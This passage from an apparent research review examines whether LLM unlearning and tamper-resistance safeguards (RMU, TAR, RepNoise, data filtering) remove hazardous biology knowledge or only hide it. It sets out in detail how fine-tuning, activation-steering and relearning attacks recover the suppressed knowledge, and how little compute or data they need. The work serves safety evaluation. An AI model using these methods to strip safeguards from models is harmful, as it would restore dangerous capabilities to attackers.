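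Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. If they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which teach models invented facts through fine-tuning, make unlearning look better than it is. Dangerous knowledge mostly comes from pretraining, and the same methods failed to remove knowledge learned that way.

This exception comes from a single dataset. In an earlier version of that dataset, retraining did recover the information, but a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. It is unclear why a few duplicates mattered so much.

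### How little training is enough

Another way to protect the third premise is to use an intervention too small, or too far from the subject, to teach the answers. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to suppress biology knowledge in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model from each method during training and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks, five that used only prompts and six that tampered with the model.

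In one attack, each model got a single training step on 64 passages, at most 33,000 tokens in total, from biology papers that were not considered hazardous. For six of the eight methods, the score on WMDP biology rose by more than 25 points. One step on so little harmless text could hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

Some of the other attacks trained on the hazardous papers, so they are weaker evidence that the knowledge was still in the model. The paper's main claim is that 16 steps are enough to undo the unlearning, but its list of settings also includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. This discrepancy doesn't affect the single-step result.

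The table shows the WMDP biology score for the best version from each of several methods and its MT-Bench conversation score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
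| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting, which sends the model's activations on dangerous topics in an unrelated direction, had the best balance of suppression and general performance. The prompt attacks raised the model's score by only 2 points, but tampering raised it by 40, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have wrongly thought the knowledge was gone. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, did so much better, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

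Prompts can also violate the third premise, because an attack tailored to one question may make the model output the correct letter even if the knowledge is not in the model. Che and colleagues therefore designed each attack to work on any question.

### Using tampering to predict other attacks

Tampering tests are useful even for a closed model, whose users can only write prompts. The developer can't try every prompt, and tampering gave a useful upper estimate of what prompts could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who trained the models. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as that attack on 60 of the 65.

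These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because 64 of the models are snapshots from eight training methods and all 65 started from the same Llama model. The exceptions also show that the estimate does not always hold.

Predicting which models would be most vulnerable was harder. The results of several kinds of tampering correlated with those of the five ordinary prompt attacks, and adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions for the worst attack (the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83). The correlations were weaker for the secret attack. The two that held up best came from the mildest kinds of tampering, deleting 15% of the weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

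When the researchers used WMDP to predict results on a different biology test from the Institute, adding tampering results to the WMDP score did little to improve the predictions in most cases. A developer can therefore use tampering to anticipate new attacks on the same kind of task, but the results may not carry over to other tasks.

### Damage that training can reverse

Even a model that seems ruined by unlearning may recover. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies the outcomes of unlearning by whether the model also lost what it was meant to keep, and whether brief retraining restores what it was meant to forget. Ideally, the model permanently loses only what it was meant to forget.

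One experiment tried to make Yi-6B, a small open-weight model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests, using gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. The model was then fine-tuned on everything it had been asked to forget. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

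| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned (%) | Forget set, retrained (%) | Retain set, unlearned (%) | Retain set, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

Accuracy on the retain set is better evidence than accuracy on the forget set, because the retraining data didn't include the retain set. At the middle learning rate, retain-set accuracy went from 6.2% back to 65.0%. Brief training on other text can't have built that ability from nothing, so it must have still been in the model when accuracy was low. Accuracy on the forget set also recovered, but this proves little because the researchers retrained the models on that set. The retrained models even did slightly better on it than the original, which suggests that the retraining taught them something.

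Both models in the lower two rows had accuracy close to zero after unlearning, but only one recovered with retraining. Before any retraining, Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's activations had moved along the two directions in which they originally varied most. The average distance was about 12 for the model that recovered and 133 for the one that didn't. This distance could help an evaluator tell suppression from destruction, although the researchers give no general threshold.

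Xu and colleagues found that retraining could restore the collapsed models, but jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision could not. Tests using only these weaker interventions would not have shown that the models could recover.

They also report a case of what they call "seemingly irreversible" forgetting that spared most other knowledge. A method that changes only the most influential weights cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retraining on part of the forget set is a much harder test, and in the main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance. The model also lost 14 points on the retain set, so the damage was not very selective.

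### Why retraining on some facts brings back others

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the directions in which a model's activations vary. When a model processes many passages from a forget set, a few directions, called the dominant components, account for most of the variation among its activations. Each of the remaining directions, called the minor components, accounts for very little.

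The researchers recorded activations in Llama 3.1 8B before unlearning (h_o), after unlearning (h_u) and after retraining (h_r). For each direction v_k, they calculated how much of the change retraining had reversed:

reversal_k = ⟨h_u − h_r, v_k⟩ / ⟨h_u − h_o, v_k⟩

The brackets measure how far a change goes along v_k. A value of 1 means retraining undid the whole change, and 0 means it undid none. Unlearning had mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but it reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

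A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern. After t steps of retraining,

reversal_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² t)

where σ_k² is the variance of the activations along direction k and c is a constant. Suppose c σ_k² is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one with a hundredth of the variance. After ten steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the change in the first and 5% of the change in the second. The minor component would need a thousand steps to catch up.

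Dominant components represent what the passages have in common, such as their topic, so training on almost any related text pushes them back towards their original values. That would explain why facts in T restore facts in V, and why one training step on harmless biology papers restored so much suppressed knowledge in the tests by Che and colleagues. Minor components represent what is particular to each passage. Xiao and colleagues argue that training on other passages does not push these components consistently in any direction, so even a long attack may not restore them.

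The mathematical analysis assumes that unlearning changes the model only slightly, so it doesn't cover the Yi-6B model that never recovered, whose activations had moved very far along dominant directions. The claim that dominant changes are easy to reverse therefore applies to moderate unlearning, the kind a developer would want in a released model.

### How much resistance newer methods add

Xiao and colleagues used this explanation to design minor component unlearning (MCU). MCU subtracts the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to work on the minor ones. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant components from the training gradients. Both build on MLP Breaking, which pushes some of the model's internal outputs away from their original directions.

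They then ran the split test from Deeb and Roger, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. These are the results on WMDP biology for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
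| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With both additions, the model still scored close to chance after retraining and had lost less than a point on MMLU. That is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested. The combination also did well on two other subjects. After retraining, the model scored 31.6% on computer security, compared with 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone, and 30.9% on the years of historical events, compared with 51.5%.

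Most of the gain on biology came from CIR. Adding MCU lowered the score after retraining by another 3.3 points, but MCU without CIR made almost no difference. The test group, a fifth of the biology questions in WMDP-Deduped, had fewer than 157 questions, so a score near 28% is uncertain by at least 7 points either way.

The evidence for MCU is better on computer security, where MCU lowered CIR's score from 37.2% to 31.6%. To check that the dominant components were responsible, the researchers subtracted the same number of random directions instead, and the score was 37.6%. This gives the explanation some support, but avoiding dominant components in the loss is not enough by itself.

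Xiao and colleagues focused on retraining attacks and left jailbreaks and lower-precision weights to future work. Their best models pass a test that models made with older methods fail. This is progress, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

### When recovery fails

Recovering suppressed knowledge can show that it was still in the model, but failing to recover it may only mean that the attack was weak. For example, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* reports that the undefended Zephyr-7B scored 65.4% on WMDP biology after 125 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology papers. A model with the paper's new defence scored 34.1% after the same attack.

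That result is less impressive alongside those of the other eight methods in the experiment, which all stayed below 40%, including RMU at 34.8% and RepNoise at 35.7%. Yet in the tests by Che and colleagues, the best tampering attack brought RMU to 57% and RepNoise to 65%, and Deeb and Roger had recovered most of what RMU hid in Zephyr-7B itself. The 125-step attack was probably too weak to recover the knowledge that remained. Its learning rate was at most a fifth of the rates that Che and colleagues used when they fine-tuned all the weights.

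The new defence pushes selected parts of the network into a range where training barely changes them. If this works, a recovery test based on training can fail even though the knowledge is intact. RepNoise also aims to make harmful fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger had to search much more widely for training settings before they could undo it, but they eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

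Their own test can also miss suppressed knowledge, because it relies on many facts being hidden in a similar way. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on T might not recover V.

### Skills and activations

The split test doesn't work for skills, because practising some examples of a skill teaches the others. Deeb and Roger had to drop WMDP questions such as those that ask which inputs make a piece of code return a certain value. A model that learns to solve a few of these can solve more, so an improvement on V wouldn't show that the skill had survived. Researchers can instead compare how fast the suppressed model and a model that was never taught the skill learn it, but few have such a comparison model for a dangerous capability.

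Some researchers look for suppressed knowledge without retraining the model. They train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer to a question from the model's activations on that question. This takes little compute, but activations reflect only what the model computes in response to a particular prompt. If unlearning stops the model from retrieving a fact, a probe may not detect the fact even though it is still in the weights. Deeb and Roger report, for example, that probes have low accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, but that jailbreaks can still extract the answers.

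A positive result from activations can also mislead. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve unlearning methods on image classifiers. They made each classifier forget one class of pictures, such as birds, and then tried to restore its ability to recognise them. They found the internal features that respond to birds, copied their values from the original classifier into the unlearned one with the difference amplified ten times, and let the remaining layers classify the image. With most of the unlearning methods, the classifier recognised birds again.

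One of the twelve methods, retraining without bird pictures, also seemed to fail. At one layer, the intervention raised the retrained classifier's accuracy on birds from 0% to 99.6%. Jang and colleagues conclude that bird features had survived from pretraining, since the retraining began from a classifier that had already learned from a large general collection of pictures. They may be right, but the intervention also supplied information about birds from a classifier that could recognise them, which violates the third premise. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to run the same test on a classifier that had seen no birds in pretraining either.

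## What a fall in general performance shows about a safeguard

A fall in utility and the absence of one can't both be evidence that a safeguard removed a capability. If a fall makes removal more likely, the absence of a fall must make it less likely. Some readers may still make both inferences, taking a fall to mean that the method cut deep enough to remove the dangerous knowledge, and stable utility to mean that it removed nothing else. Judging removal by utility is tempting because utility scores are easy to obtain and most papers on safeguards report them, while recovery tests are slow and can fail for reasons unrelated to removal.

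Removing everything a model gained from a forget set can take away useful abilities, as Yoon and colleagues argued, though a perfectly precise method would not change its scores on harmless tasks. Methods that only suppress knowledge also lower general performance in some cases and not in others, so a drop supports removal only to the extent that drops are more common after removal than after suppression.

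Some invented figures show how weak that support could be. Suppose a fifth of safeguards really remove the knowledge, and 60% of those lower utility noticeably, compared with 50% of the safeguards that only suppress. After a drop, the chance that a safeguard has removed the knowledge is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 23%

which is barely more than the 20% at the start. Now suppose that 95% of the safeguards that remove knowledge withstand a good recovery test, and only 20% of the others do. Passing that test raises the chance from 20% to 54%.

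### Four readings of a drop

Suppose a safeguard against dangerous biology lowers a model's MMLU score from 58% to 50%. The drop has at least four possible causes, and they leave different evidence.

| What happened | Where scores fall | What restores them |
|---|---|---|
| The model lost harmless knowledge that shared weights with the hazard | Neighbouring subjects, in every format | Teaching the knowledge again |
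| The model has the harmless knowledge but hides it along with the hazard | Neighbouring subjects and questions with similar wording | Brief training on other facts, or a change to the activations |
| The model knows the answers but gives them in the wrong form | Tests that demand a particular format | Another format, or a grader that reads the whole answer |
| Training damaged the network generally | All subjects, and ordinary text | Sometimes brief general training, sometimes nothing short of long retraining |

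Problems with the form of the answer are the easiest to check for, and they can be large. Łucki and colleagues trained an early version of their refusing model only on prompts in the layout that chatbots use. With the same weights, it scored 28.7% on the biology part of WMDP in that layout and 46.8% without it. The 18-point difference came from the layout of the prompt.

Losing knowledge and hiding it are harder to tell apart because both lower scores on related subjects. In the same study, a model trained to refuse only biology questions scored 33.5% on computer security, down from 42.6% for the original model and nearly the same as a model trained to refuse computer security questions (33.7%). Removing facts about pathogens seems unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of networks. More likely, the training also made the model avoid answering other questions that looked hazardous.

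A developer could find out whether a safeguard suppressed or removed general knowledge by running the split test from the previous section on harmless facts. Suppose a model's score on introductory virology has fallen from 70% to 45%. The developer retrains it on half of the facts and tests it on the other half. If the score on the untrained half returns to nearly 70%, the safeguard had suppressed the facts. If it stays near 45%, the facts are probably gone. This is easier than testing for hazardous knowledge because nobody has to handle dangerous material.

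General damage lowers a model's performance on all tasks, including predicting ordinary text. The knowledge may still survive, as it did in the nearly ruined Yi-6B model that recovered after brief retraining.

### Three models with nearly the same hazard score

The results from Łucki and colleagues are a good test of both inferences because their three safeguarded models came from the same original, Zephyr-7B, and ended with almost the same score on WMDP biology. The original scored 58.1% on MMLU and 64.4% on WMDP biology. The last column below shows how much of the lost WMDP biology score the best attack in their main comparison recovered. NPO's figure, for example, is (47.4 − 29.5) / (64.4 − 29.5), or 51%.

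| Safeguard | MMLU (%) | WMDP biology (%) | After best attack (%) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.1 | 29.9 | 64.7 | 101% |
| NPO | 52.1 | 29.5 | 47.4 | 51% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 49.7 | 27.9 | 57.3 | 81% |

RMU is a counterexample to the inference that a steady utility score means precise removal. It lowered MMLU by a single point and brought the hazard score close to guessing, yet all the knowledge was still there. The attack that recovered it changed no weights. The researchers had access to the original model, found the main direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer, and cancelled that shift while the model answered. One direction per layer can't carry the answers to 1,273 questions, so the answers must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. (The extra 0.3 points over the original are well within sampling error.)

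A large fall in general performance doesn't always mean that a safeguard has removed a capability thoroughly. DPO lowered MMLU by 8.4 points, the most of the three methods, while NPO lowered it by 6.0. Yet attacks restored far more of the lost hazard score under DPO than under NPO. The most effective attack on both was fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set.

The NPO model can recover more than 51% of the loss. Ten examples of harmless biology from the retain set brought it to 52.7%, which is 66% of the loss, and 1,000 such examples fully restored all three models. Łucki and colleagues see "signs of deep unlearning" in NPO because of its resistance to attack, and it was the most resistant of the three. Its drop in MMLU is not further evidence of this, since DPO had a larger drop and less resistance.

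The attacks brought back much of the dangerous knowledge but left most of the general loss in place. Fine-tuning on the five examples restored 29.4 of the 36.5 points that DPO had taken off the hazard score, but only 1.5 of the 8.4 points it had taken off MMLU. For NPO, the attack restored 17.9 of 34.9 points on the hazard score and 1.2 of 6.0 on MMLU. If the same damage had caused both losses, the two scores should have recovered together. Longer training on general text might well have restored MMLU too, but that would only show that the general knowledge had also been hidden.

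The two scores can even move in opposite directions. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the NPO model's activations, its hazard score rose from 29.5% to 45.1%, while its general performance on MMLU fell from 52.1% to 45.6%.

The results on computer security fit the first inference better, because larger drops in MMLU went with less recovery. MMLU fell by 1.0 point under RMU, 2.9 under NPO and 3.1 under DPO, and the best attacks recovered 95%, 74% and 71% of the loss on the security questions. But the original model scored only 42.6% on these questions and lost only 9 or 10 points under NPO and DPO. An error of 2 points in one score would change the share recovered by about 20 percentage points, so the difference between 74% and 71% is not meaningful.

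### Making the drop larger

Perhaps these drops were too small, and a method free to do more damage would remove the knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested whether the retain loss was preventing removal. They used RMU to try to remove Llama 3 8B's knowledge of the years in which 20th-century events happened, and gradually reduced the weight on the retain loss from 1,000 to 0.

At first, accuracy fell on the forgotten years and hardly changed on the retain set. Stronger settings then pushed retain accuracy down to 25%, about the level of guessing. Even then, retraining the model on some of the forgotten years brought its accuracy on the others back to a high level. The stronger settings had destroyed the model's general performance without removing the facts.

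That detailed series covers only one method and one set of facts. In the other experiments on knowledge from pretraining, retraining often worked even with no retain loss, though there may have been exceptions.

Their best evidence of actual removal came with a small drop. Retraining mostly failed to restore the invented birthdays after gradient difference or training on false answers, although retain accuracy had fallen by no more than 5% of its original value. So all four combinations of utility and recovery occur:

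| | The knowledge came back | The knowledge mostly did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| **Utility held** | RMU on biology: MMLU down 1.0 point | Gradient difference on invented birthdays: retain accuracy down 5% at most |
| **Utility fell** | DPO on biology: MMLU down 8.4 points | Gradient ascent on Yi-6B at the highest learning rate: retain accuracy down to zero |

### Paying for resistance to tampering

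Some developers knowingly accept a drop in exchange for a safeguard that is hard to undo. The best-known example is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained against simulated attackers. It works as follows:

1. Apply an ordinary suppression method. TAR's pushes the activations on dangerous text towards random directions, with a different direction for each token.
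2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous text for 64 steps.
3. Measure how well the attack is working at several points along the way.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and change them so that the attack would work less well, while a retain loss protects harmless text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 750 times in all.

In symbols, the training tries to

minimise λ_t E[ℓ_t(attack(θ))] + λ_r ℓ_r(θ)

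where θ is the weights before the attack, attack(θ) is the weights after it, and E averages over the simulated attacks. The loss ℓ_t is low when the attack has failed, ℓ_r is the retain loss, and λ_t and λ_r set how much each one counts. Calculating exactly how θ affects attack(θ) would cost too much, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of ℓ_t matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, after which it fell as usual. They got much better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading probability evenly over all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

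"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested the biology version of TAR on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The average score on WMDP biology after an attack was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also lowered utility, measured on the MMLU questions outside biology, from 67.3% to 54.7%. In chemistry and computer security, TAR lowered utility by 11.7 and 7.5 points, respectively, and kept the average WMDP score after an attack below 29%.

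The researchers also tested incomplete and weaker versions of TAR, and those results are evidence against a link between a large drop in general performance and a deep change, even though these figures seem to show one.

| Version | General questions (%) | WMDP biology before attack (%) | WMDP biology after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial suppression only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
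| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, with λ_t = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, with λ_t = 4 (the final version) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The initial suppression lowered utility by 7.6 points and gave little protection against tampering. Training against simulated attacks without that first step lowered utility by only 4.8 points and gave almost exactly the same protection as the final version, which lowered it by 12.6. The first step is still needed to keep the hazard score low before an attack. Raising λ_t from 1 to 4 lowered both utility and the hazard score after attack, which Tamirisa and colleagues describe as a trade-off, but this change added little protection for the utility lost. The version with λ_t = 1 had already lowered the hazard score after attack by 30.6 points with a 4.8-point loss of utility, while the change to 4 lowered the score by another 4.7 points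 with a further 7.8-point loss.

In the row for simulated attacks only, the attacks lowered the hazard score from 47.3% to 35.5%, although they were supposed to bring dangerous knowledge back. This is probably because fine-tuning a TAR model on dangerous text breaks it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that whenever TAR kept the hazard score low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if the aim is to make misuse harder, but the low score is not evidence of removal, because testing a model that has collapsed under attack can't show whether the knowledge was in its weights beforehand.

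Harmless fine-tuning did not have this effect. Training the biology version of TAR on economics texts raised its score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazard score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This is the opposite of what happened with the models of Łucki and colleagues, where the hazard score recovered but general performance mostly did not. However, the TAR model may have learned something new from the economics texts rather than recovered lost performance.

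### What re-testing found

TAR proved less robust than its early results suggested. Its developers claimed at the time that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested TAR and RepNoise against the kind of attack each was meant to withstand, changing only the order of the training examples, the training software, a few settings, or the wording around the test questions. These small changes could make the defences much less effective, and a different random order was sometimes enough to defeat either one.

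Tamirisa and colleagues investigated and found two faults. Their retain set had contained a lot of dangerous material, which left the model open to attack through prompts. They cleaned the data, retrained the models, and no longer saw that weakness. They also found that a software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default, so the test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. With the seeds corrected, TAR consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but results varied between runs at 1,000. In their revised paper, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

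TAR's utility score could not have revealed either fault. A reader who took the large drop as a sign of thoroughness would have been more confident in the original claim without good reason.

Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench, which discards attacks that ruin the model, to test a TAR model released by TAR's developers. They also tested CRL, a defence that trains the model to represent harmful prompts similarly, so that it can't answer them in detail.

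| Llama 3 8B Instruct | MMLU-Pro before attack | Worst StrongREJECT score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | about 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

CRL kept its general performance but gave almost no protection in the worst case. TAR lost 27 points on MMLU-Pro and lowered the worst score by 0.12. Most of TAR's loss came from wrong answers, but part came from how it formatted its replies. In 22% of them, it wrote out an option without the letter that the grading program looked for. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the loss to such failures to follow instructions, although their regrading with a language model raised the score by only 6 points, to 24%.

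TAR gave some protection. After malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its average score from a second version of the StrongREJECT judge was 0.41, compared with 0.76. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found it substantially more resistant than the undefended model, with attack success rates between 9% and 62%. But a higher refusal rate doesn't show that knowledge has been removed, because a model can refuse to use knowledge it still has.

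### Drops that come from bad answering habits

Two other defences in TamperBench reduced general performance even more. CTRL rewrites training data into text that a model finds more predictable, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. T-Vaccine disturbs selected layers during safety training. Hossain and colleagues trained defended versions of two Llama 3 8B models with the settings from the original papers, except that they shortened CTRL's training because the full length badly damaged the model. The defended models' MMLU-Pro scores fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, yet their average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

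A model that had only lost its knowledge would score about 10% by guessing, so something else had to be wrong with models that scored 7–9%. The researchers read the replies and found that the CTRL model kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. Without the examples, it often repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options. The T-Vaccine model also copied the examples or stopped before giving an answer, and without examples it refused too often.

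Hossain and colleagues then ran a control that few papers include. They fine-tuned the same model on CTRL's starting data, without the rewriting, and the MMLU-Pro score fell to 3%. The drop had come from the data or the training settings, so it wasn't evidence of what the defence had done.

The choice of utility test also mattered. On a different Llama model, CTRL left helpfulness about the same by its developers' own rating, although the MMLU-Pro score fell sharply. T-Vaccine's developers had measured utility only after further fine-tuning on particular tasks, so they may not have intended the model to work well before then.

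CTRL and T-Vaccine are meant to make a model's refusals last, not to remove knowledge, so their failure doesn't show that removal is impossible. However, it shows that a model can fail almost completely on a general benchmark and still, after tampering, write harmful answers that a judge rates as specific and convincing.

### Whether better tuning changes the picture

Judging these defences by their default settings or against such strong attacks may be unfair, since several were designed for weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned two defences, Booster and a variant of TAR, against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. Booster trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker as little as possible.

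Tuning made the safeguards more effective. Under the weaker attack, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it lowered the Llama 3 8B base model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The TAR variant lowered the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Tuning also reduced the loss of general performance in five of six cases. With Booster, the loss on MMLU-Pro for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and with the TAR variant, the base model's loss fell from 13 points to 7.

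Tuning generally improved protection against the weaker attack while reducing the loss in general performance, which undermines the idea that a drop measures protection. If a stronger safeguard had required the lost points, reducing the loss should have weakened it. Much of the original drop therefore added no protection. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every version of both defences, tuned or not, still scored at least 0.82.

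### What a drop is good evidence of

A drop larger than the sampling error is good evidence that the released model is worse for legitimate users on the kind of task tested. A developer has to weigh this loss against the protection gained, whatever caused the drop. The drop is also reasonable evidence that the training affected more than its target, if a control like the one for CTRL rules out the data and settings as the cause.

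A drop in general performance may also limit what an attacker gets. StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer is but not whether it is correct, so a tampered TAR model that still gets only about 18% on MMLU-Pro may be less dangerous than its StrongREJECT score of 0.76 suggests. TamperBench measures its 10% limit on lost utility from the defended model's own score, so an attack can pass without restoring the performance lost to the safeguard. But a developer can count the drop as protection only after showing that an attacker can't easily reverse it. Xu and colleagues reversed one with brief retraining, and a drop caused by answers that leave out the option letter would be even easier to fix.

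A steady utility score is evidence that the harmless abilities covered by the test have survived, but it doesn't show whether dangerous knowledge has been removed. Filtering the pretraining data can keep such knowledge out of a model with little loss of general performance. However, a model trained with RMU also lost just one point on MMLU, and it kept all the knowledge that RMU was supposed to remove.

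## Methods that aim at removal, and what they cost

### Leaving the material out of training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*, the study by Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute from the first section. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on filtered text. This gave them a model that was not trained on the dangerous material and a nearly identical one that was, which most research on unlearning lacks.

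Their filter has up to two stages:

1. A list of keywords picks out suspicious documents. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, compiled the list from the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents pass at this point, which keeps the process cheap.
2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, some with labels from experts. Running it took about 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

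The models trained first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with more specialised material. The "strong" filter removed every document flagged by keywords, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the first batch and 9.4% of the second. The "weak" filter did the same to the first batch but used the classifier on the second, removing only 5.0%. The classifier therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the strong filter removed from the second batch. Many of those were presumably harmless biology, and removing them is a loss even if benchmark scores don't reflect it.

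O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Before testing the models, they therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

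The 46% figure also means that recovery tests using the full benchmark may overstate how much knowledge an attack recovers. The attacks in the previous section raised the NPO model's score from 29.5% to 47.4%, but part of that rise could come from the model picking long answers again. RMU's return to 64.7% is too large to explain this way.

On the test without answer options, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking (called representation rerouting in the section on recovery tests). O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of ability outside biology, which they measured with MMLU minus its biology subjects and three tests of common sense and reading.

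They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

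One attack, which adjusted the filtered models' internal activations and left their weights unchanged, was surprisingly effective at raising their multiple-choice scores. It did not raise their scores on the test without answer options, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it relied on general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

### How much resistance 10,000 steps represents

When an attacker fine-tunes a suppressed model, the number of steps needed to restore the capability measures how well the safeguard hid the knowledge. For a filtered model, which is the never-taught reference model or close to it, the number of steps measures how hard the subject is to teach. This second number is the denominator of the recovery ratio from the second section. If a safeguard fails after a tenth of the training that a filtered model withstands, its ratio is at most 0.1.

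Even so, the attack took little compute. Each fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of what the models had already been trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount", and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

They think data would be the harder thing to get. Making the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, so an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time to build a comparable collection. Really dangerous material might be even harder to collect than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. But the argument depends heavily on how well an attacker would do with a smaller or sloppier collection, which nobody knows.

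### What filtered models can still do

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often failed even then, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

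How much this matters depends on the task. The researchers point out that a person who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That seems right for a question with a one-line answer, but it's less convincing for a project that draws on fifty papers, where the model would help by combining them. The models in this study were too weak to test that, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored about 50% on WMDP biology and didn't train any of them to follow instructions.

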